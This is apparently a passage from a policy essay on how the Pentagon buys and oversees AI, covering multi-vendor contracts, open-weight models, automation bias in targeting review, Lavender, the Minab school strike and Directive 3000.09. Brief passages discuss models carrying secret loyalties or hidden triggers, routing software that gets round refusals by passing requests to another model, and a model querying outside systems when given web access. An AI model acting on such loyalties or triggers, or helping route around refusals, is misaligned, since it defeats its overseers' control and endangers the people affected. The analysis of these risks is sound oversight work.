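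Secret loyalties are more dangerous when there are few systems. A single corrupted model could reach every unit if there is one supplier, but only a quarter of them if there are four equal suppliers, and the other developers' models could help monitor it. Forethought therefore wants armed forces to buy AI from several independent projects, but adds that this may not be enough if the suppliers all used the same company's AI to design their systems. A quarter of an army is also much more than a few battalions, so dividing the supply helps only if the other three-quarters can resist.

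The number of developers also matters for exclusive access. Forethought expected that number to shrink as costs rose, which would make it easier for one group to pull far ahead. Epoch AI recorded frequent changes of lead, which suggests that no company had pulled far ahead by mid-2026. But companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, so public rankings leave out models that a few executives already have.

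Contracts with several suppliers may not spread the risk if everyone then chooses the same model. The officers in the hacked-adviser scenario had alternatives but used the best system, which is the choice the capability argument supports. An army could reduce the risk by having some headquarters use a different model, even a slightly weaker one.

Having more AI suppliers would not address the replacement of human staff. Forethought suggests putting small groups of autonomous weapons under different lower-ranking officers, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. Those subordinates could still refuse orders however many suppliers there were, though the force would act somewhat more slowly.

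## The case for many suppliers and for models the state controls

Emil Michael told a conference in Washington in May 2026 that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI and that this would never happen again, Defense One reported. The vendor was Anthropic, and the dispute with it had left the Pentagon without a ready substitute for Claude.

Michael says a sole supplier might have fallen behind its rivals even without the dispute. Others who distrust dependence on one company would go further, and want the government to run open-weight models on its own machines, commission models for military work only, or rebuild the technical staff it has lost.

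### Counting the eight companies

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for work on secret and top-secret networks. The War Department's press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, promises an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". Michael described the companies as a mix of open-source developers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Only some of them could supply a replacement if a frontier model became unavailable.

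| Company | What it mainly brings | Could it have replaced Claude in May 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Google, SpaceX | The models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok | Yes, after approval and integration |
| Nvidia | Chips, and the open-weight Nemotron models | For some tasks |
| Reflection | Open-weight models | No, it had not released one |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Cloud hosting | Mainly by hosting another company's model |

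Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, also singles out OpenAI, Google and SpaceX as the companies bringing top-tier models. SpaceX is included because it now owns xAI. Senator Warren (2026), in her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, asked Hegseth why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, a start-up founded in 2024 that had no public model. Reflection unveiled its first model, Beam, on 5 October, five months after the agreement, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*.

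Some of the eight also depend on one another. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection will pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 for computing in its Colossus 2 data centre, under a deal that either company can end with 90 days' notice after the first three months. A dispute between them could delay the next version of Beam, but it wouldn't stop the copies already running on government machines. Nvidia has invested $800 million in Reflection, and Business Standard's *Nvidia in talks to deepen investment in or acquire AI startup Reflection* (2026) describes early talks about a purchase. If Nvidia bought Reflection, the Pentagon would have seven suppliers instead of eight.

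Even the three frontier developers are not interchangeable. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Michael was defending a policy, but if he is right, a tool that relies on Grok's speed may work badly with ChatGPT. The contracts may also differ. Warren asked whether all eight companies had agreed to the same terms, and how the Pentagon compares their models' accuracy. If one contract ruled out a use that another allowed, the first company's model could not take over that work.

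Signing an agreement also doesn't make a model available on a network. Breaking Defense reported that the companies' systems had approval for classified networks but that some contracts were unfinished, while DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) said it was unclear whether all eight had full authorisation. Even on the unclassified portal, ChatGPT arrived about eight weeks late. It was expected in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, but arrived on 31 August after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

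### Making a model replaceable

An army might use a tool that reads field reports and lists the bridges its trucks can still cross. If engineers write the tool directly for one model, its instructions, error handling and answer format will all suit that model, and switching to another supplier's model may take weeks of work.

Wei and Shu would put a layer of state-owned software between such tools and the models. The bridge tool sends its request to this layer, which chooses a model and puts the request into the form that model accepts. The answer comes back in a common format that lists, for example, the bridge, its condition, the source report, and the model's confidence and exact version, so the tool works the same way whichever company's model read the reports. The layer also holds the state's rules on review and approval, so they stay the same when the supplier changes.

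Models that share an output format can still differ in how reliable their answers are. Suppose that when Model A reports 80 per cent confidence that a bridge is safe, it is right 80 per cent of the time, but when Model B reports the same confidence, it is right only 65 per cent of the time. An army that sends trucks over every bridge rated at least 80 per cent will lose more trucks after switching to Model B, even though the software runs without errors.

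An institution can catch this by keeping the instructions it gives its models and a test set of old reports with known answers. It runs each candidate model on them, rewrites the instructions where necessary and sets a new confidence threshold. The test set has to be fairly large. If one model is right 95 per cent of the time and another 92 per cent, testers need about 1,000 reports per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They may need fewer if both models read the same reports. The institution also has to keep the test set from suppliers, who could train their models to pass it.

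Security officials need to approve the second model while the first is still working, and to approve new versions as they appear. Wei and Shu want the state to be able to "pin" a version, staying on it until the next one has passed its tests, and to return to the old version if the new one is unsatisfactory. This conflicts with Hegseth's rule that new models should enter service within 30 days. It also requires the supplier to keep the old version available, unless the state holds a copy.

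The institution then has to practise switching. On a chosen day it cuts off the main model, sends the work to the backup, and measures the delay and the extra errors. This can expose a lack of spare capacity. If four models share the work equally and one drops out, each of the others must do a third more, which is possible only if they normally run at no more than 75 per cent of capacity. With two models the limit is 50 per cent, so having more suppliers can reduce the cost of spare capacity. Staff also need to practise working without any model, in case the shared layer fails and cuts off every model.

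Wei and Shu have not tested this architecture in the field, and they withhold parts of their method, the "Energetic Paradigm", as a trade secret, so outsiders can't check those parts. Their paper covers interfaces, version control and fallback modes, but not the stored test sets or rehearsals needed to know whether the fallback would work.

The Pentagon's experience with cloud computing is a reason for caution, because it shows that a department can have several suppliers while each of its systems depends on one. Rand Waldron of Oracle considers the Pentagon's cloud contracts a blueprint for buying AI, and the main one lets the military buy from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Yet Toh and Mullins point to a Navy cloud system that could not be moved off Microsoft's Azure without being rebuilt. Maven poses a further problem for Wei and Shu's design, because users reach the models through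 a platform that Palantir owns.

### Comparing answers and shopping for them

Access to several models might make people better at checking them. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that users who compare answers start to see that the systems don't all work the same way. She also wants the Pentagon to train users to resist automation bias. Comparing answers won't reveal an error that all the models make.

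But easy switching could weaken any refusals developers build into their models. Suppose each of four models independently refuses an unlawful request 95 per cent of the time. An official who tries all four has about a 19 per cent chance that at least one complies, compared with 5 per cent for a single model. The routing software could do this automatically if its designers treated a refusal like an outage and passed the request to the next model.

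Wei and Shu want the state to control how a model decides which requests to refuse. This would stop a company from vetoing lawful operations, but also from blocking unlawful ones. To keep a check on unlawful operations, a government could have the software hold every refused request for review by someone outside the requesting official's chain of command. The review would take time, even when the model had refused a legitimate request by mistake.

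### Open weights on government machines

A commercial supplier can change or withdraw its model even if it has many competitors. If the government runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the maker can't switch off that copy, alter it or read what users ask. The US Energy Department has a similar arrangement with Reflection. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the department will get models it can customise for its own data, and that the company will use the department's computers for the research projects.

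At present, relying on an open-weight model means accepting a weaker one, especially for a government that wants an American model. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that Beam, Reflection's American model, scored 80.1 on Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work, while the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 90.6. On another coding test, DeepSWE, Beam was almost 30 points behind. FutureSearch puts it 16 points behind the leading open-weight model on a broader index. Beam is therefore further behind the frontier than the best open-weight models, which usually trail it by a few months.

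The Pentagon could run a Chinese model on an isolated network, where its developer couldn't withdraw it. But examiners can't yet reliably tell from a model's weights whether someone has trained it to misbehave under certain conditions. An enemy can also download any open-weight model and spend months looking for inputs that fool it.

Beam has 501 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 500 gigabytes, which a single large AI server can hold, but a department with thousands of users would need many servers, and engineers to run them. The department would also have to do more of the safety testing itself. Reflection was still testing Beam when it announced the model, and Help Net Security reports that Beam began to query other large language models when given web access. A government that adopted Beam for independence would have to block these queries to avoid sending its data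 to outside models again.

Nvidia publishes the training data and recipes for Nemotron as well as the weights, according to the newsletter issue *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*. With the data and recipes, government engineers have a better chance of finding out why the model behaves as it does, and of training a successor if Nvidia stops developing it.

### Models built only for military work

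In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf and two colleagues argue that it may be necessary to keep commercial models out of military systems. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. Commercial developers train their models on vast amounts of material from the web, where an adversary can plant misleading data. This material also contains personal information that could help someone identify and track targets. An army that trained its own model on data it had collected and checked would know much better what had gone into the model.

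Adapting a commercial model to military data would not meet this standard, because the new model would inherit the old one's training. The army would have to train a model from scratch, and that model would have a narrower range of skills. A model trained on drone images might recognise a missile launcher well, but it couldn't summarise reports in Arabic or draft a supply plan. Each additional job might need its own model, with its own data, testers and updates. Examples of rare or new enemy equipment would also be hard to collect before a war.

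A narrow model is easier to test than a chatbot, however, because nobody can list everything that users might ask a chatbot. If a system sorts vehicles into 30 types, testers can show it many images of each type, in different weather and from different angles. Purpose-built models therefore look most promising for identifying targets, where the task is narrow and an error can kill people, and make less sense for drafting emails.

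### Rebuilding public capacity

Toh and Mullins would have the government keep buying commercial technology, but they want it to be able to develop, maintain and oversee the most important parts of its AI infrastructure, especially the data systems used to train models. They write that government planners set the terms on which industry produced weapons during the Second World War. From the end of the 1970s, the government increasingly outsourced this work and lost much of its own ability to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. It expected competition to make innovation faster and cheaper, but the defence industry consolidated after the Cold War and costs did not fall.

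The same could happen in AI, which weakens any plan that relies only on having many suppliers. Government engineers could maintain the means of switching even as companies merged or left the market.

Toh and Mullins accept that the government would have to absorb upfront costs and some inefficiency. Delay may be the bigger problem, because the military would have to compete for engineers with companies that can pay them far more. But it wouldn't need enough staff to train a frontier model. Even a team that only maintained the common interface, test sets and data formats would make each commercial contract easier to leave.

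### South Korea's two routes

American allies have to consider that the US government, as well as a company, might restrict their access to American models. In August 2025 the South Korean government chose five domestic teams to develop national models, aiming for at least 95 per cent of the performance of leading foreign ones. If they succeed, the country will have an alternative to American suppliers, but it will have to keep paying for new versions as the leading models improve.

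South Korea has also taken a quicker route with American help. The start-up Reflection was part of a US-brokered deal to build "sovereign AI" there, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026). With the weights on Korean machines, Reflection could not shut down a model already in use, but South Korea would still rely on an American firm for the next one. US officials are planning more such deals to promote American technology and keep out Chinese alternatives, so the deals probably reduce dependence on China more than dependence on the United States.

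Allies that choose different models could still work together. Wei and Shu suggest that allies agree on common formats for sources, restrictions, logs and human approval, and let each country choose its own model. A Korean headquarters could then send an American one a list of safe bridges that its own model produced, along with the reports the list is based on and the name of the officer who approved it.

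## Do people still catch the machine's mistakes?

Supporters of relying on the best models expect them to make fewer mistakes. Critics expect reviewers to catch fewer of the mistakes that remain. Both can be right, so what matters is the product of the two:

*harmful errors that pass = the machine's error rate × the share of its errors that reviewers miss*

Suppose 5 per cent of the recommendations an army gets from a model are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those errors. The errors they miss make up 1 per cent of all recommendations. If the army switched to a model that was wrong 1 per cent of the time, that share would be no higher even if the reviewers stopped checking altogether. If the new model were wrong 2 per cent of the time, they would still have to catch half of its errors to keep the share at 1 per cent.

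This is only a rate, and the harm also depends on volume. If every recommendation is for a strike, a rate of 1 per cent means 10 wrongful strikes in 1,000 recommendations and 30 in 3,000. The formula also leaves out good recommendations that reviewers reject, and those rejections can also lead to deaths.

More recommendations also mean less time for each. Twenty reviewers on ten-hour shifts can spend 12 minutes on each of 1,000 recommendations. If the system then produces 3,000 and the command cuts the team to five, they have one minute for each. A reviewer with 12 minutes could open the original image and compare it with an older one, but one minute is barely enough to read the summary. Reviewers could skim the obvious cases and save their time for the doubtful ones, but only if they can tell which are doubtful.

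### Friend or enemy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in training.

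People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they got advice. When the advice came from the AI, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. They changed their answer 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most.

Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, though. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing may as well follow a well-tested adviser.

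In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in training, but the description made little difference to the civilians.

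The 8 per cent includes only cadets who changed a right answer to a wrong one. A cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI would have kept the answer and let the error through, so the share of errors that the cadets would miss as reviewers is probably higher.

Kahn and her colleagues counted rejections of correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and the two groups seemed equally likely to reject it. But the number of trials roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include people who already agreed with the AI. It is therefore weak evidence that either group distrusted the AI.

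### Advice from language models

Those experiments did not use language models. The closest tests with language models come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in how to use AI and judge its output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations offered to half the doctors. Those doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while the doctors offered unaltered recommendations scored 85 per cent.

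The doctors still got many of the altered cases right. Their preferred diagnosis was correct in 76 per cent of all cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group. If the planted errors didn't affect their answers on the three unaltered cases, they were right on about 62 per cent of the altered ones, whereas they would have been right on almost none if they had copied every faulty recommendation. Their miss rate was therefore about 38 per cent, though some of them may never have looked at the faulty advice. At that rate, if a model were wrong 5 per cent of the time, doctors would miss errors in 1.9 per cent of all its recommendations.

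People can also make a good model's results worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with the model may have rejected good answers or asked it poor questions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

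There is less evidence from military settings. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 30 people 50 news articles about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria and asked them to brief a commander. Half had an AI tool that answered questions, cited its sources and summarised articles. Under time pressure, the participants with the tool produced better assessments, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experts. One of the researchers works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The experiment measured how much the tool helped, but the researchers did not plant errors in its answers to test whether participants would notice them.

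A US Air Force test in the autumn of 2025 compared plans made by military staff with plans made by six AI tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that evaluators judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable, compared with 48 per cent of the staff's. These figures may not hold in war, because the organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems, and the company behind the best tool had carefully prepared the data for it. If they did hold, review by the same staff might well do more harm than good. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the test, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

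### Checking a picture and checking a plan

Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US Army War College monograph, explains why language models can be harder to check than image classifiers. An operator can check a classifier's "tank" label against the sensor data, but nobody can know in advance whether a language model's plan of attack will work. Pfaff's *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) adds that even the outcome may not show whether the plan was good, because the best available plan may fail and a plan based on bad reasoning may succeed.

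Whether people catch a model's mistakes depends on the task as much as on the type of model. An analyst can check a language model's summary against the original reports, especially if it cites them, as the tool in the Syrian exercise did. Military Strategy Magazine reports that tests with staff officers at the War College found that language models lacked reliable arithmetic, geographical reasoning and long-term memory. Ordinary mapping and logistics software can check a plan's distances and fuel, but not its claim that the enemy will retreat when attacked from the north. If a model leans towards escalation, all its drafts may too, and a reviewer who sees only those drafts has nothing to compare them with.

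In Pfaff's example of good practice, software flags an odd formation of armoured vehicles. The soldiers suspect that it is a feint or that the vehicles are protecting something, such as air defences. They then look for radio signals or supply trucks that would support one explanation over the other. This takes time, and the soldiers have to come up with their own explanations.

Longer documents take more time to check. In a staff exercise described in Small Wars Journal, intelligence and executive summaries grew from at most about three pages to an average of 20 with AI. The article counts this as a gain in depth, but at two minutes a page, a careful reader would need 40 minutes instead of about six.

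People often don't check the machine's answer, even when they can. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

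Pfaff draws on work by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. In the formula, a lower error rate can raise the miss rate, the share of errors that reviewers fail to catch. This would cancel the benefit completely only if the miss rate rose by the same factor as the error rate fell. If a model's error rate drops from 5 to 2 per cent and the miss rate rises from 20 to 40 per cent, 0.8 per cent of recommendations are harmful and pass review, down from 1 per cent.

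### The Patriot batteries in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The soldiers queried the aircraft electronically and got no reply, probably because its identification equipment had failed. A British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide, and that their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, and killed the pilot.

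Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also found that operators had learned to trust the software.

That trust was especially risky because friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms. With the nine real missiles, that makes 13 alarms, almost a third of them false. An operator who knew only that the software was right 99.99 per cent of the time would have trusted each alarm far too much.

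Overriding the machine can be more dangerous than trusting it. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported on Lavender, an Israeli military system used in the Gaza war. Six unnamed intelligence officers told them that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a check of a sample had found it right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

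The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, and a reviewer who checked only for a man's voice or name would have missed almost every wrongly marked man. Kahn and colleagues think the officers' account of reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say the military's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

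That would put the main human decision earlier in the process. When commanders accept a lower level of confidence, they get more targets, and a larger share of them will be wrong. Even a careful reviewer may be unable to tell which ones. No public record shows how long the typical review took or how many names reviewers rejected.

### Human review in the Iran campaign

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials. The school, which had its own website, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images examined by Amnesty International show that a wall separating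 the two was built between 2013 and 2016.

US officials have said on the record that people remained in charge. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Hegseth's testimony to a Senate committee that "humans make decisions". Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. Neither statement covers how long reviewers had or what they could see. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. They were still waiting for an official explanation when Military Times published its article later that month.

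The more detailed accounts rely mostly on unnamed sources:

- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the site probably came from a target list that people had compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did.
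- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. It is also unclear whether Central Command carried out an optional check of the underlying intelligence.
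- The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which retells a Bloomberg report, says an unreleased Pentagon investigation also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

The accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date, but they differ on the role of AI. Albergotti's sources thought AI would probably have caught the error. On this evidence, Minab looks more like several people checking a target against the same faulty record than a clear case of a person approving a machine's mistake. More time would have helped them only if they had used it to check other sources.

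Lawyers and analysts may have examined many fixed targets months or years earlier, so the strike on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours doesn't mean that reviewers checked them all that day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 after a month, or about 430 a day. The later strikes could be more informative, because a growing share of targets was presumably new or moving as the prepared list ran down. According to Albergotti, military AI mostly helps to identify those kinds of targets.

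Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed but that people might be unable to keep up. Critics gave a similar warning at a hearing in Washington in September (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). These are informed opinions, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published how many recommendations reviewers received or rejected, or how long they spent on each.

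Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. If the same rate held for proposed targets, human reviewers would have to catch 39 of every 40 errors to keep the mistakes they miss to 1 per cent of all proposals.

### Training, delay and a second opinion

The West Point results are an encouraging sign that training helps, but the academy selects its students, and the cadets had scored far better than the civilians even during practice. The doctors in Pakistan relied on faulty advice despite their 20 hours of training. They might have done worse without the training, but the trial had no untrained group. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that a short introduction to AI could increase reliance on it.

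Practice on a system's actual mistakes seems more promising. Airport security staff already see fake images of weapons mixed in with real luggage scans. A targeting team could similarly plant known errors, as long as the software removed them before anyone acted on them. This would also measure the miss rate, which is usually unknown. If reviewers caught 160 of 200 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 74 and 86 per cent, provided the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones.

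Forced delay has some experimental support outside the military. In a 2021 online experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard, people chose ingredients for healthier meals with help from a simulated AI. They followed bad advice less often when they had to make their own choice first, request the advice or wait for it. But people least liked the designs that reduced reliance the most, and officers under pressure may find ways around them.

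A minimum review time would also limit how many recommendations a team could approve. At five minutes each, five reviewers can handle 600 in a ten-hour shift, and the command would need 25 reviewers to handle 3,000. Commanders who want speed will probably resist such a rule, but without one they can quietly shorten each review whenever the volume rises.

Having the software explain its answers is a weaker remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that people defer to AI more when an answer is hard to verify. It also finds that explanations don't consistently help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

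A second reviewer could help much more. If two reviewers each independently miss 20 per cent of errors, together they miss 4 per cent. With a model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, harmful errors that pass would fall from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. With the same staff, though, each reviewer would have half as long for each recommendation. And if the errors the first reviewer misses all come from an outdated database, a second reviewer using the same database will miss them too. At Minab, a second reviewer would have needed a recent image, the 2019 note or an internet connection to catch the error. It also helps if each reviewer decides before seeing the other's decision.

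Other models can supply the second opinion more cheaply. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which averaged the judgements of three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because they received both aids, the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The researchers also planted the errors, so the trial doesn't show how well the traffic light would flag mistakes that ChatGPT made on its own.

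## What the law requires of human judgement, and who enforces it

A commander who finds forced delays or planted errors inconvenient can drop them unless a rule requires them. No US statute sets a minimum review time for AI-assisted targeting or limits the share of errors that reviewers may miss. The closest thing to such a rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy on weapons. Congress considered putting parts of it into law in 2026.

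### What the directive requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

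A commander can exercise that judgement well before a strike. Many warships carry a gun that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. The crew may have only seconds to react, so their main decision is when to turn on the automatic mode. Someone who launches a drone to hunt for radars chooses the area, the time limit and the type of target, and the drone may then attack individual radars without further approval. In 2018 the US government told a UN meeting in Geneva that the appropriate level of human judgement differs between weapons and situations, and that exercising it doesn't require manual control.

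This flexibility makes sense for missile defence, where waiting for a person to approve each shot could mean losing the ship. But it makes a violation hard to prove. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

The directive is more specific about design and testing. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Operators must be trained and have controls they can readily understand. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before they enter service, though the deputy secretary can waive this review in urgent cases. These rules help give operators the information, skill and authority to act as a human check, but they set no minimum time for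 a decision.

### Why targeting software largely escapes it

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows software to find, track and rank potential targets, as long as an operator decides which ones to attack. Maven does much the same work, but it isn't itself a weapon. If an officer approves a target in Maven, a person has selected it, whether the officer studied it for 12 minutes or 20 seconds.

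The directive therefore normally requires two rounds of senior review for a drone that picks out ten radars by itself. It requires neither round for software that proposes 1,000 targets a day, provided an officer approves each one, even though the software's errors could kill far more people.

The law of war applies in both cases. Attackers must take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military, a duty the Pentagon accepts in its Law of War Manual. But what is feasible depends on the circumstances, so a commander with hundreds of targets to strike can argue that a short review was all that was feasible.

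### An overdue revision and a new doctrine

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that orders an update of the directive. Small Wars Journal reports a deadline of 90 days, or 3 September, with a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the new version by early December.

Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the previous update, in January 2023, left the core of the directive unchanged. A law firm warns in a summary on Mondaq that the next update could radically change the American approach. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would prefer a more limited update of the definitions. For oversight of systems like Maven, the most important change would be to extend the senior reviews to software that selects targets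 for people to approve.

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum aims to keep AI systems controllable and lines of accountability clear. Accountability may make commanders more careful, but it doesn't give reviewers more time or newer satellite images.

The military has already revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a version that was approved in April 2026 but not released to the public. A new chapter discusses future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", while at present a human initiates them.

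Suppose a team can review 100 proposed strikes in an hour and 150 arrive. If each strike needs approval, 50 wait, but if the system acts unless someone stops it, those 50 go ahead without review. The same team would be a much weaker check under the second rule, because any shortage of time would lead to strikes instead of delays.

The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement describes current practice, so it doesn't conflict with a chapter about the future.

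### The Senate's defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, which would turn much of the directive into law and add to it. The Arms Control Association describes these main requirements:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system, see adequate monitoring data, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control.
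- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon's testing office must check that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The department must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- Nobody may use AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The framework covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it could apply to targeting software that the directive largely leaves out. Records of target selection could then settle disputes like the one over the software's role at Minab. The repository might also help measure how well reviewers catch errors. If reviewers reported catching 40 errors and investigators later found 10 that they had missed, the miss rate would be at least 20 per cent, and higher if other errors were never discovered. The estimate would also depend on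 staff reporting near misses honestly, which they may not do if a report can damage a career.

None of these requirements sets a minimum review time or a maximum miss rate. The committee text also gives less specific protection against domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' proposals did.

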